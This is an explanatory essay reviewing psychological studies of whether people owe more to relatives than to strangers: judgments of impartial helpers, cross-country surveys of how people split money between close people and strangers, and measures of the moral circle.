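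McManus later pointed out a weakness in this design. Participants gave their views on obligation after learning what John had done, so they might have first decided that he was a good or bad person and then found a duty to match. In a study published with Jordyn Mason and Liane Young in 2021, he asked about the obligation before revealing whom the person helped. The 611 participants, all Americans from the survey site Prolific, answered on scales from 0 to 100. One group compared strangers with siblings, another strangers with cousins, and a third cousins with siblings. As before, the stories described every relative as practically a stranger in other respects.

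People asked in advance still saw a stronger duty to relatives. When a stranger and an estranged sibling both needed help, participants rated the obligation to the stranger at 25 on average and the obligation to the sibling at 43. For a stranger and a cousin, the averages were 25 and 38. Participants saw some duty to strangers, but even the duty to a sibling averaged less than half of the scale's maximum.

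People rated a helper's moral character 10 points lower for choosing a stranger over a sibling (59 against 69) and 4 points lower for choosing a stranger over a cousin (64 against 68). Even choosing a cousin over a sibling lowered the rating by 7 points. The penalty was larger when the neglected relative was a sibling, and it would probably be larger still for a daughter the helper sees every day.

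But unmet obligation accounts for only part of the reversal. When the helper had to choose whom to help, participants who saw a bigger difference in obligation also tended to see a bigger difference in character, with correlations of .18, .39 and .19 in the three groups. When only one person needed help, the correlations were close to zero (.07, .03 and −.03). Participants who saw the least duty to help a stranger didn't give the most credit for doing so, although they should have if the lack of duty explained the extra credit. McManus concedes that the link may be more complicated than he had assumed. He also notes that when only one person needed help, each participant compared two different stories, which could have hidden a weak connection.

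All of these participants were American adults, and both age and culture may affect the feeling that we owe strangers less. In *How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations* (2022), Marshall and colleagues asked children and adults in five societies who had a duty to help someone in need. Younger children generally said that parents, friends and strangers all did. Older children and adults tended to put parents first, friends second and strangers last, more sharply in some societies than in others. Young children may not distinguish what is good to do from what one must do, so their answers don't show that they hold an impartial view of duty. Still, the findings suggest that people learn the view that they owe strangers less, and that where they grow up affects how strongly they hold it.

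### When helping strangers does more good

John is a poor example of an impartialist because his two neighbours need the same help. Someone who gave everyone equal weight would have no reason to prefer the stranger and could choose by tossing a coin. Participants may have wondered whether John had something against his cousin. A fairer test would give the impartial person a reason for her choice, such as helping more people or meeting a more serious need.

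In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) used two dilemmas in which someone can help either a relative or strangers. Susan, a grandmother who has won $2,000, can pay to have her grandson's car fixed or give the money to a charity that supplies mosquito nets. Janet, an engineer, can spend the weekend cheering up her lonely mother or helping to rebuild houses for families who lost theirs in a flood. Susan's choice is very close to that of the parent with $5,500, but with a car repair instead of a tutor.

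Each of the 192 participants in the first study read about one woman's decision. In two larger studies, 953 and 485 participants rated someone who had said what the woman in the story should do. The table compares ratings of the partial person, who sided with the relative, and the impartial one, who sided with the strangers. All the scales run from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Study 1: partial / impartial | Study 2: partial / impartial | Study 3: partial / impartial |
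|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 5.91 / 5.93 | 5.10 / 5.04 | 5.33 / 5.30 |
| Loyalty | 6.55 / 4.64 | 5.95 / 4.50 | 6.13 / 4.56 |
| As a friend | 6.10 / 5.05 | 5.39 / 4.78 | 5.39 / 4.88 |
| As a spouse | 6.09 / 4.90 | 5.25 / 4.55 | 5.34 / 4.55 |
| As a boss | 5.33 / 5.33 | 4.75 / 4.70 | 5.02 / 4.66 |
| As a political leader | 4.53 / 5.13 | 4.08 / 4.46 | 4.50 / 4.51 |

Participants judged the impartial person to be just as moral but much less loyal, and a worse friend and spouse. A friend could reasonably worry that if Susan left her grandson's car unrepaired to help people she had never met, she might also put strangers first when the friend needed a lift to the hospital.

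The wording of Studies 2 and 3 may have made the drop in perceived loyalty larger. The impartial person explained that making more people happy was "more important than any duties she has to her grandson", which many people who give to charity would never say. Participants might have judged the grandmother less harshly if she had admitted that she owed her grandson something and apologised to him about the car.

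Participants showed no general distrust of the impartial person in money games. In Study 2, they could send up to 30 cents to the person they had just rated. The researchers doubled whatever they sent, and the other person decided how much to return. Participants sent about 18.5 cents to both the partial and the impartial person, and expected the impartial one to return slightly more. Study 3 used a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. In this game, 71 per cent cooperated with the partial person and 72 per cent with the impartial one. When asked which person they would rather have as a partner, participants in Study 2 split almost evenly, but in Study 3, 62 per cent chose the partial person and 28 per cent the impartial one.

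The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale separates impartial beneficence from instrumental harm, and the public holds only support for instrumental harm strongly against a person's character. In Study 2, someone who accepted killing one person to save several was rated 4.37 for morality, compared with 5.55 for someone who refused (d = 1.04). The corresponding difference between the partial and impartial helpers was 0.05.

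According to McManus, a 2017 paper by Hughes, *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love*, did find that participants judged people who helped several strangers instead of one relative as less moral than people who did the opposite. Participants also judged people as less moral for merely saying that they favoured helping the strangers. McManus adds that neither Hughes nor Everett and colleagues separated kinship from shared history. Janet's mother presumably brought her up, and participants may have thought that Janet owed her something in return. The distinction matters for a theory of why blood ties count, but hardly at all for the parent and her daughter, since real families have a shared history.

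*Biased benevolence*, a 2022 paper by Law, Campbell and Gaesser, used stories in which a donor gave to a distant cause, for example overseas, instead of helping someone closer. As McManus describes the results, the average participant found the gift less and less acceptable as the person who went without changed from a compatriot to someone from the donor's town, then a friend, then a relative. McManus et al. suggest that campaigners may persuade more people by describing the good they can do for strangers without drawing attention to what their families give up.

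### From average ratings to numbers of people

Nearly all of these results are averages, and an average can fall because a few people react strongly. Suppose ten people rate John on a seven-point scale. When he helps the stranger instead of his cousin, three of them lower their rating by three points and the other seven rate him the same. His average falls by 0.9 points, and a researcher could report that "participants judged him as less good", although most of them did not.

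McManus came to think that his own work had this problem. He went back to six data sets in which the averages showed the full reversal and counted the individuals who showed it too. These were people who rated someone who helped a stranger above someone who helped a relative when only one needed help, and below when both did, by any margin. Between 6 and 31 per cent of participants did so, depending on the sample. The two highest figures, 62 and 59 out of 203 people, came from the 2021 study, which used 0–100 scales. The other figures were probably lower because of their shorter scales, since people with only five or seven numbers to choose from often give two helpers the same one.

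*Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* (McManus, Young and Sweetman, 2023) reports two judgements separately for the 2021 data. Fifty-one per cent of participants gave more credit for helping a lone stranger than for helping a lone relative, and 55 per cent gave less credit for choosing a stranger over a relative than for the reverse. The figure of at most 31 per cent counts only people who made both judgements, so it understates how many think less of someone who puts a stranger first.

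These figures also give reason to doubt that both judgements come from a single way of thinking about duty. If the judgements were independent, about 28 per cent of people would make both (0.51 × 0.55), and around 30 per cent did. Participants who admired John for helping a stranger were hardly more likely than participants overall to rate him lower for abandoning his cousin. The reversal in the averages looks more like the result of two separate tendencies, each found in about half of the participants.

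These results count against the claim that most people condemn impartial helpers. Although 55 per cent of the American participants rated the helper who chose a relative more highly, this includes anyone who rated that helper even one point higher out of 100. The other 45 per cent rated the two equally or preferred the one who chose the stranger. Helpers who chose strangers over relatives still averaged 59 and 64 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so participants typically considered them fairly good.

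Readers of psychology seldom see figures like these, and they tend to assume that a finding describes most participants. McManus and colleagues showed 588 members of the public and 244 researchers a typical write-up of an experiment, and half of them read about the reversal. They then asked what share of participants the phrase "people judged" referred to. Among those who read about the reversal, 88 per cent of the public and 80 per cent of the researchers thought the phrase meant more than half, and professors did no better than students.

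### How far the counts can be trusted

The person-level figures are rough too. Participants in the 2021 study rated each kind of helper only once, on a slider with 101 positions. Someone who saw no difference between two helpers would rarely pick exactly the same number for both, so she would usually appear to prefer one by accident. Random ratings would produce the full reversal about a quarter of the time, not far below the share of participants who showed it.

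McManus and colleagues tried to reduce the noise in four more experiments with a total of 5,200 people. In one, participants first practised on descriptions that ranged from a moral saint to a moral monster. In another, they saw all the stories before rating any. A third used stories that were identical except for who received the help, and a fourth let people say that they could not express their view on the scale. The averages reversed every time, but the share of individuals who fitted the pattern stayed between 17 and 27 per cent. Showing all the stories first and matching their content even lowered that share.

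This makes several kinds of careless measurement a less likely explanation. It doesn't rule out noise, because no participant rated many helpers of each kind. McManus recommends that future studies have participants do so, since it is the best way to average out accidental differences, and accepts that the true percentages could be much higher or lower than his.

The full reversal was the most common of the 13 possible patterns in the 2021 data. It described about 30 per cent of people, while the next most common pattern described only about 13 per cent. One could also defend the original claim on this ground, but a pattern that most people did not show is poor support for a general claim about moral psychology.

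The re-analysis of Law, Campbell and Gaesser's work gives a far more dramatic but less informative result. Only 3 of 97 participants in one experiment and 30 of 397 in another rated the donor lower at every step from compatriot to relative. But four ratings can fall into 24 orders, so random answers would match this pattern about 4 per cent of the time, and a person who thought it equally bad to pass over a friend and a relative would not match it. Many of the other participants may well have disapproved of neglecting one's family. McManus and colleagues also note that even the averages did not support every step of the published claim.

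Everett and colleagues can't answer the question with their ratings, because each participant judged only one person. Comparing ratings from different participants can also mislead. McManus and colleagues cite an experiment by Birnbaum in which people who rated the size of the number 9 gave it a higher score than other people gave to 221, presumably because 9 is large compared with other small numbers. Similarly, an impartial grandmother may seem perfectly moral until people compare her with a partial one.

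In the 2018 studies, between 79 and 83 per cent of participants said that the grandmother should pay for the car. Only 55 per cent said that the daughter should stay with her mother instead of working on the houses, so a large minority favoured the strangers when helping them would take a weekend. Participants in the first study did not regard either choice as morally wrong. A clear majority would therefore advise the parent with $5,500 to hire the tutor, but they wouldn't necessarily blame her if she bought bednets.

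### Where people want impartiality

People do not always favour partiality. Fowler, Law and Gaesser, in *Against empathy bias* (2021), asked participants to imagine feeling empathy for someone close to them and someone distant who needed similar help. McManus reports that participants, on average, rated equal empathy as the most morally right response, followed by more empathy for the close person and then more for the distant one. Only 32 per cent of participants ranked the three in that order. The finding fits claim (a), that every life has equal worth, but it is not evidence for (c), that we must give strangers the same weight as our families.

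A person's job can change how others judge their conduct as well as their feelings. In the fifth study by McManus et al., 196 people read stories about people whose position requires them to be fair. In one story, Debbie, a professor, receives emails from two students who want to talk about graduate school on their only day off. One is a stranger and the other is her cousin's daughter. Debbie arranges to meet one of them for coffee. Participants rated her as a better person when she met the stranger (4.65 out of 7) than when she met her relative (4.30), with an effect size of 0.28. They also thought her more trustworthy and more faithful to her obligations. Another 192 people read about everyday favours, such as help with furniture, and judged the person more favourably for helping a relative.

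Someone who accepts claim (b), which requires equal treatment only from a neutral position, but rejects (c) would judge this way. Judgments of obligation and moral character again moved together, but the duty now came with Debbie's post instead of being owed to her family.

Participants preferred impartial professors by 0.35 points, less than the 0.78 points by which they preferred partial neighbours. Equal treatment doesn't fully explain the preference for impartial professors. Two students with the same request have the same claim on Debbie, so a strictly fair professor would have no more reason to pick the stranger than to pick her cousin's daughter. Participants may have been rewarding her for avoiding any appearance of favouritism. When only one student wrote and Debbie turned her down, the family tie made no difference to the ratings. These averages don't show how many people hold professors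 to a different standard from neighbours.

Everett and colleagues also asked how good a president of the United States the partial and impartial people would make, a role further still from that of friend or spouse. Participants rated the impartial person higher in the first two studies, but there was no difference in the third. This mildly supports the idea that people want impartiality from those who govern them, though the stories participants read, about a grandson's car and a mother's weekend, have little to do with governing.

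*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett et al., 2021) describes an experiment on pandemic dilemmas with nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries. Some participants read about leaders who took a position on instrumental harm, such as whether younger patients should get scarce ventilators before older ones. Others read about leaders' positions on impartial beneficence, such as whether a country should keep medicine for its own citizens or send it wherever people needed it most. Participants trusted leaders less if they endorsed instrumental harm and more if they endorsed impartial beneficence, both in the trust they reported and in whom they chose to look after a charitable donation.

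Trusting a national leader who sends medicine abroad goes further than approving of a fair professor, because a leader has a special obligation to her own citizens, and many of them would say her job is to look after them first. But she is distributing a public supply of medicine, not her own savings. A voter can trust her for sending some of it abroad and would probably still expect her to visit her mother on a free weekend.

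## How people divide money between those close to them and strangers

Judgements of people like John and Susan show that others notice when someone passes over a relative, but they don't measure how much more a friend or cousin counts than a stranger. Researchers can measure this by asking people to divide a sum of money between the two. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports the largest study of this kind, the Global Universalism Survey.

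The polling company Gallup surveyed 63,788 people in 60 countries in 2020 and early 2021, mostly by telephone. The samples were nationally representative, and the countries contain 85 per cent of the world's population. Interviewers asked people to suppose they had earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in local money, but had to give it all to two people with the same standard of living.

Each respondent made three decisions. Two paired a stranger from the respondent's own country with someone closer. The survey picked these two closer people at random from five options: a family member, a friend, a neighbour, a person of the same religion, and a person of the same ethnic background. The third decision paired a stranger from the respondent's country with a stranger from anywhere in the world.

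Respondents could not keep any of the money, so a generous person and a miser might give the same answers. The survey measures how evenly people spread their concern for others, not how much concern they have. Cappelen and colleagues call the share given to the more distant person "universalism", and they count an equal split as full universalism.

### From a split to a weight

A simple model turns each split into a pair of weights. Suppose the respondent gives a weight of a_G to the closer person's good and a_S to the stranger's, and that each extra dollar helps a recipient less than the one before. The model uses the logarithm, ln, to represent this. If x is the closer person's share, the respondent chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

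a_G ln(x) + a_S ln(1 − x)

At the best split, moving a dollar in either direction gains nothing, which means that a_G / x = a_S / (1 − x). Solving for x gives the closer person's share:

x = a_G / (a_G + a_S)

If people divide $1,000 between a friend and a stranger in proportion to the weight they give each, someone who weighs the two equally gives each $500, and someone who gives the friend three times the stranger's weight gives the friend $750.

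On average, respondents gave the closer person 63.4 per cent of the money and the stranger 36.6 per cent. This split implies that the closer person counts about 1.7 times as much as the stranger.

That number depends on the model's use of a logarithm. If the benefit of each extra dollar fell more steeply, with the square of the amount, the same split would imply a weight of 3. If it fell with the square root, the weight would be only 1.3. The model also ignores the money that recipients already have. To someone with an ordinary income, the thousandth dollar is worth nearly as much as the first, so even a slight preference for a friend could justify giving her almost everything. The weights are therefore more useful for comparing people than for measuring how much more anyone values a friend's good than a stranger's.

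The average also combines very different relationships. People favoured relatives most in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends came second in 42. Family members received 22 per cent more than people who shared only the respondent's religion. Respondents also favoured compatriots over foreigners fairly strongly, even though most compatriots are strangers too.

### A quarter of people, half of all decisions

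Around 26 per cent of respondents split the money equally every time, but equal splits made up 50 per cent of all decisions because other respondents also split equally some of the time.

Half of all decisions split the money equally, but only 26 per cent of respondents split it equally in all three of their decisions. Among 100 respondents, those 26 would account for 78 of the 150 equal splits. The other 74 would account for the remaining 72, or about one of their three decisions each on average. Similarly, 15 per cent of decisions gave everything to the closer person, but only 6 per cent of respondents did this every time.

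Half of all choices were impartial, but that share would overstate support for impartiality, because a person who treats a neighbour and a stranger alike and then gives a friend $800 does not believe that everyone counts equally. The figure of 26 per cent is a better guide to how many people might hold that view.

Even 26 per cent probably overstates the share of people who would treat their families like strangers. Because each respondent was asked about only two of the five kinds of closer person, about 60 per cent never had to choose between a relative and a stranger, and about 30 per cent were asked about neither a relative nor a friend. The parent with $5,500 might have been asked to divide money between a neighbour and a stranger, a fellow Catholic and a stranger, and a compatriot and a foreigner. She could have split it equally each time without revealing how she treats her daughter.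 Since people favoured relatives more than anyone else, consistent equal splitters are almost certainly rarer among those who were asked about a relative.

At the other end, 17 per cent of respondents gave the more distant person no more than a fifth of the money overall. Most people fell in between, favouring the closer person but still giving the stranger some of the money.

### A moral view or a lapse?

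People often do things they think they shouldn't, and favouring friends could be one of them. To find out, the survey instead asked a randomly chosen half of the respondents how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right.

With this wording, the closer person's average share fell by 0.6 points from 63.4 per cent, whereas an equal split would have required a fall of 13.4 points. If favouritism were mostly a lapse, the average should have moved much closer to an equal split. In VoxEU's *Moral universalism*, a summary for general readers, the researchers conclude that most of the variation in people's answers reflects disagreement about what is right.

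This is fairly direct evidence that strong impartialism is not a majority view. A respondent who gives her friend $700 when asked to do the right thing does not think that favouring friends is wrong. She doesn't seem to be rewarding her friend for being a better person, since telling some respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people made no significant difference.

It is less clear that people regard favouring their friends as a duty, because "morally right" can mean either required or merely acceptable. Someone who thinks giving a friend $700 or $500 is equally acceptable can answer $700 under both wordings. Only someone who believes equal treatment is required has to answer $500.

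The survey was also poorly suited to detecting when people fall short of their principles, because they had nothing to gain by doing so. A man who believes he ought to treat everyone alike may find this easy with imaginary money and much harder when his brother asks for a loan. The one small sign of people falling short was that men gave strangers less than women did, and this gap shrank by roughly a third when the question mentioned what was right.

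### Is the rich West unusually universalist?

Joseph Henrich has argued that Westerners are unusually willing to treat strangers as they treat those close to them. According to Athias and Ventelou's summary of his account in *Universalism Across Private and Collective Allocation Channels*, the Western Church brought about cultural changes that made people more independent and more considerate towards those they had no ties with. In particular, the Church helped break up the extended families people had relied on. On this view, impartial beneficence would be an extreme form of a Western habit.

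Cappelen and colleagues tested whether universalism is unusually high in the rich West and concluded that it is not. Richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist, though with only 60 countries the correlation between universalism and income per head (−.24) falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The average share given to the more distant person ranged from about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel to 46 per cent in Ethiopia.

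The 13 countries that the researchers class as both rich and Western all fall in the middle of the ranking. Norway ranks highest of these, at 17th, followed by the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom, while Greece, France and Germany are 40th to 42nd. The 16 countries above Norway are all poor or middle-income, and most are in Africa or Latin America. Countries next to each other in the ranking often have nearly the same average, so exact places mean little, but the Western countries are clearly not at the top.

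Westerners seem unusually universalist when compared only with people in rich countries outside the West. Seven of the 13 Western countries rank above all of those countries, which include Japan, South Korea and Israel. A psychologist who compared Americans only with the Japanese would have to survey Ethiopians, Zambians and Brazilians too to learn that Westerners are not unusually universalist.

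The ranking depends partly on how the researchers corrected the data. Respondents gave the closer person less than half in about 11 per cent of decisions, and the researchers suspected that in many of these cases the respondent had mixed up the two recipients. To check, they compared the decisions with answers to a question about whether the respondent had helped a stranger in the past month. Among people who gave the more distant person half or less, those who gave more were more likely to have helped a stranger, as expected, but among people who gave over half, those who gave more were less likely to have done so.

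The researchers therefore reversed the answers of 4,328 people, 6.8 per cent of the sample, who had never favoured the closer person and had favoured the more distant one in at least half of their decisions. The most common pattern among them was to give the more distant person everything every time. Reversing an equal split changes nothing, so the correction doesn't affect the 26 per cent who always split equally. But it may have recorded a few people who really did favour the more distant person as strongly favouring the closer one.

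The correction greatly changes some countries' ranks. India ranks third from the bottom with it and first without it, so India's rank deserves little weight. The Western countries move much less. Germany ranks highest among them in the uncorrected data, at 18th, so the conclusion that the West is not unusually universalist doesn't depend on the correction.

#### Where Western Europe does stand out

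Western Europeans were particularly even-handed between compatriots and foreigners. The negative relationship with national income comes entirely from decisions between people in the same country, where the correlation was −.43, compared with −.01 for decisions between compatriots and foreigners. So national wealth doesn't explain why Western Europeans treat foreigners more equally, and a country can be even-handed in one kind of decision but not the other.

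Some of Henrich's explanation may still be right even if Western countries are not the most universalist. The table shows how a country's universalism correlates with several features of its society, before and after adjusting for differences in income.

| Feature of the country | Correlation | After allowing for income |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Christians | .45 | .55 |
| Marriage between cousins | −.32 | −.44 |
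| Tight extended families in the past | −.18 | −.42 |
| Reliance on irrigation in the past | −.33 | −.38 |
| Democracy | .22 | .42 |

People tend to be more universalist in countries where extended families are looser, as Henrich's account predicts. The irrigation result fits the related idea that farmers who had to build and maintain canals together learned to put their neighbours first.

The share of Christians is harder to interpret. The Western Church's medieval rules on marriage can't explain why Ethiopia comes first, because most Ethiopian Christians belong to churches outside that tradition. Countries that differ in religion or marriage customs also differ in many other ways, so these correlations don't show what causes what.

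Cappelen and colleagues tested the effect of democracy more carefully by comparing people of different ages within countries. People who had spent more of their lives under democracy were more universalist. Each extra point in a person's lifetime average on a ten-point democracy scale was associated with giving about 0.4 percentage points more of the money to the more distant person. The effect is small and is not statistically significant in the uncorrected data. A comparison of migrants from more and less democratic countries also suggested a link between democracy and universalism.

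#### Education, cities and politics

In Western countries, the survey weakly supports the usual picture there of an impartial person as an educated city dweller. Graduates and people in big cities each gave the more distant person more than others did, but by less than one percentage point. In poorer countries, both groups gave the more distant person less than others did. In rich countries outside the West, city dwellers were slightly more universalist, but graduates did not clearly differ from people without degrees.

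If education made people impartial everywhere, graduates in poorer countries would be more universalist too. Western universities may teach something distinctive, or they may attract students who are already universalist. A Western researcher who knows mostly graduates in large cities could still easily believe that education makes people impartial.

In the West, universalists are more likely than other people to support immigration, protecting the global environment and reducing inequality. These links are roughly twice as strong as in other rich countries, and in poorer countries universalism explains very little of people's political views. Universalists may be easier to recognise in the rich West because they tend to be on the same side in politics, although they are no more common there than elsewhere.

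#### How many Westerners always split equally?

The figure of 26 per cent who always split equally is for the whole sample, and the published article gives no separate share for the 13 Western countries. Those countries' averages are close to the world average, which suggests a similar share, but very different mixes of people can produce the same average. The researchers have made their data public, so a fairly simple calculation would give the Western share.

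In an earlier American survey, reported in *Moral Universalism* (Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann, 2021), 6,591 people divided an imaginary $100 in 16 different decisions. They gave the closer person about $62 on average, very near the worldwide figure, but split the money equally in only 27 per cent of the decisions. The share of people who split equally every time must have been below 27 per cent, and probably far below it, because that figure also includes equal splits by people who made them only some of the time.

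This doesn't show that Americans are less impartial than other people. The American survey used an on-screen slider, which makes it easier to choose an amount like $54 than in an interview. It also gave people 16 chances to split the money unequally, instead of three. The share of people who "always" split equally generally falls as the number of questions rises, so the global figure of 26 per cent would probably be lower if the interviews had included more questions.

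### The poor at home and the poor abroad

Gallup also asked some respondents whether their government should focus on helping the country's own poor rather than the poor elsewhere. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). Average scores ranged only from about 1.3 to 1.7 across all levels of universalism.

Even the most universalist respondents, who gave a foreigner as much as a compatriot, agreed on average that the national poor should come first. Their disagreement with that statement was only about 0.17 points higher on the four-point scale than that of respondents who gave the foreigner nothing.

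These answers may be consistent. A woman may divide her own money equally between a Norwegian and a Kenyan and still think that Norway's government, which Norwegians elect and pay for, owes more to Norwegians. She would be more impartial in her own life than she wants the government to be. This reverses the common view that officials must be impartial while private citizens may favour their own.

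Athias and Ventelou asked a representative sample of 1,017 people in France to divide €40 between two people living in the country, one French and the other an outsider. Respondents then said how they would want the French state to divide the same sum, first as money and then as spending on healthcare. They gave the outsider slightly less, by up to 10 per cent, when the state was paying than when they divided the money themselves.

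The same people tended to be even-handed in all three tasks, with correlations between .71 and .79, so the French don't apply wholly different moral standards to themselves and the state. Still, how people divide their own money is a slightly misleading guide to how they think public money should be spent.

### Imaginary money and real behaviour

Dividing imaginary money costs people nothing, so Enke and colleagues tested whether people make similar choices with real money. They had 273 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk divide both imaginary and real money, a week apart. The two sets of choices correlated at .50 after a correction for random error. Another 79 people made the real choices twice, and their first and second choices correlated at .45. Imaginary choices therefore predicted real ones about as well as people's first real choices predicted their second.

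This supports the use of imaginary money, but it gives weaker support for the stability of people's answers. With a correlation of around .5, many people who look like universalists one week will look less like them the next. The test also left out family and friends. Participants chose between a stranger and someone who shared their hobby, age group, race, politics or religion, and they would probably be less willing to give real money to the stranger if the other person were their sister.

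Enke and colleagues also asked the larger group of Americans about their donations over the past year. Universalists had given less to local churches and community groups and more to national and global charities. For every extra dollar out of 100 that people gave to strangers in the survey, they had donated about 5 per cent less to local religious organisations and about 1 per cent more to global charities. These figures rely on people's memories and honesty, but they suggest that the imaginary splits are related to whom people help in practice.

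Universalists gave slightly less in total than others, although this difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for age, income and other characteristics. They also reported having fewer friends, spending less time with them and feeling lonelier. This is consistent with the studies by Everett and colleagues, in which participants expected an impartial person to be a worse friend. However, people with few friends may also come to treat everyone alike because they have nobody in particular to favour.

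#### Equal shares and the greatest good

None of these decisions requires people to give up anything of their own, so someone who cares about nobody else could look like a full universalist. This is somewhat less of a concern in the French survey, where people who treated outsiders more equally with personal gifts were also more generous when dividing money between themselves and another person.

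A group can endorse self-sacrifice more strongly than others do and still be less impartial, and religious people are an example. A devout woman may well be more willing than her neighbours to donate a kidney, but also more likely to give it to someone from her church. Religious Americans scored slightly higher than others on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale's beneficence statements, most of which call for self-sacrifice. In the Global Universalism Survey, however, religious people gave the more distant person 1.2 percentage points less than non-religious people did, and the difference was larger in the West.

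People who split money equally may also not be trying to do the most good. Enke and colleagues asked people to divide money between two strangers in one decision where the most unequal split produced the largest total. Nearly 70 per cent still chose equal shares. A person who cared only about the total good might have accepted the inequality. Some people who split the money equally in the global survey may likewise have been following a rule of fairness rather than weighing everyone's well-being.

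Finally, both recipients always had the same standard of living, just as John's two neighbours needed the same help. If the stranger were in greater need, even someone who gives considerably more weight to people close to them could still favour the stranger.

Suppose the parent would give her daughter $900 of the $1,000. The formula then implies that she weights her daughter's good nine times as heavily as a stranger's. Saving a child's life surely does more than nine times as much good as a year of tutoring, so by her own weights she should buy the bednets. If she hires the tutor anyway, she may give her daughter far more weight than her split implied. Or she may not be weighing one child's good against the other's at all, because she thinks she owes her daughter the lessons but doesn't owe anyone the nets.

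## How far concern reaches, and why compatriots still come first

The parent with $5,500 thinks a child in Malawi matters. She would save that child if she could do it by pressing a button, and she would be appalled by anyone who refused. But she cares much less about people in Malawi than about people at home. Impartial beneficence requires both breadth of concern, which is about who counts at all, and equality of concern, which is about how much each person counts. A survey that measures only breadth will greatly overcount impartialists.

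A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose welfare she thinks matters. Peter Singer popularised the phrase in a 1981 book. According to Graham et al. (2017), most people probably feel both that they should care more for those close to them and that they should extend their concern as far as they can. People differ in what they do when these feelings conflict.

### Thirty entities in four zones

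Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Expansiveness*, introduced a scale that combines breadth and strength of concern. Respondents place 30 entities, from relatives to plants and murderers, in one of four zones:

- The inner circle (3 points) is for those who deserve the highest concern. The respondent has an obligation to ensure their welfare and feels personally responsible for how others treat them.
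- The outer circle (2 points) is for those who deserve moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation.
- The fringes (1 point) are for those who deserve minimal concern and to whom the respondent has no obligation.
- Outside the boundary (0 points) are those for whom concern would be extreme or nonsensical.

The total can range from 0 to 90. In the first study, 117 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk averaged 44. The entities come in ten groups of three, so each group can receive up to 9 points.

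| Group | Average score (out of 9) |
|---|---|
| Family and friends | 8.90 |
| In-group | 6.40 |
| Revered people | 5.39 |
| Stigmatised people | 5.35 |
| Out-group | 4.52 |
| Animals with richer mental lives | 3.85 |
| Environment | 3.53 |
| Animals with simpler mental lives | 2.64 |
| Plants | 2.52 |
| Villains | 1.10 |

Nearly everyone gave family and friends the maximum score. Out-group members averaged about 1.5 points each, halfway between the fringes and the outer circle, so the typical respondent had some concern for them, but much less than for family and friends.

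The total score does not show this drop. A woman who puts three relatives and friends in the inner circle and the other 27 entities at the fringes would score 36. A man who puts 12 entities in the inner circle and excludes the other 18 would also score 36, although she excludes none. Totals also vary a good deal between similar groups. In the second study, 119 Americans from the same website averaged 54.

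Even the gap between family and outsiders is hard to interpret, because the zones refer to obligation as well as concern. The parent could put foreigners in the outer circle because she feels less responsible for them, and still believe their lives are worth as much as her daughter's.

The scale does predict some relevant answers. In the second study, high scorers were more likely to say they would give a kidney to someone outside the family (.25) and to put humanitarian aims abroad ahead of national ones (.42). Effective altruists also score higher than comparison groups, according to *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*.

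### The heat maps

The best-known picture of moral circles is a pair of heat maps in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019), one for American liberals and one for conservatives, drawn over concentric rings. The conservatives' map is brightest near the centre, while the liberals' is brightest much further out.

The heat maps come from a study of 131 Americans on Mechanical Turk, of whom 64 were liberals and 36 conservatives. Participants did two separate tasks with the same 16 categories, which ran from immediate family through "all people on all continents" to "all things in existence". In one, they divided 100 "moral units" among the categories. In the other, which produced the heat maps, they clicked on the ring that best represented how far their moral circle extended.

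Each click on the maps marks the outer edge of a person's circle of concern, so someone who clicks on the ring for all living things has also included her daughter. Many people have instead taken the maps to show how participants allocated the units. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, reproduces a post by the writer Rob Henderson, who took the map to mean that liberals care mainly about plants and lifeless things like rocks. Big Think points out that the maps don't show either side caring more about any particular category.

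The paper's caption makes the mistake easy to make, because it describes the maps as "indicating highest moral allocation" and gives their colour scale in units, as if the maps came from the other task.

In the task with 100 units, more conservative participants gave more of their units to human beings (a correlation of .32), while strong liberals came closer to an even split between humans and everything else. But because the total was fixed, giving more to nonhumans meant giving less to humans. When Waytz and colleagues let another 263 people hand out as many units as they liked, the correlation between conservatism and the human share fell to .14. Liberals and conservatives also gave human beings similar totals, although these are hard to take seriously because they ranged from 10 to 10⁵³.

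Neither version measures whether people weigh individuals equally. A man who gives 10 units to his immediate family of five and 10 to the billions of people on all continents treats the two categories alike, but he gives each relative more than a billion times as much as each stranger. An impartialist would give nearly everything to the largest categories.

#### Do liberals put strangers first?

Dolan (2026) reports in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* that right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security have used the maps to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families. In *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested that claim with the Moral Expansiveness Scale. They used a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, four earlier online samples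 totaling 3,201 people, and a new sample of 899.

Liberals and conservatives both cared most about those closest to them. Liberals cared more than conservatives about outsiders and nature, but politics explained only about 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in concern for distant groups. People who cared more about human out-groups also tended to care slightly more about their relatives.

This last result is weaker evidence than it looks. Most people already give their families the top score and can give it to everyone else too, so the scale can hardly detect a trade-off. Law and colleagues therefore also asked the 899 participants to divide 100 points. Liberals gave more points to plants and future generations than conservatives did and slightly fewer to family and friends, who still came first in every political group.

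The average liberal is therefore no more an impartialist than the average conservative, at least in the sense of treating strangers like family. But these group averages could easily mask a small minority of liberals who do treat everyone equally.

### How steeply concern falls

Some people's concern drops less sharply with distance than others'. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this drop in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*. They adapted the Moral Expansiveness Scale to 18 kinds of people. For each respondent, they took the average score for a family member and a close friend and subtracted the average for fringe groups, such as foreigners, refugees and people with a mental illness. In their first study, the close pair averaged 2.86 out of 3 and the fringe groups 1.57, a drop of 1.29 points.

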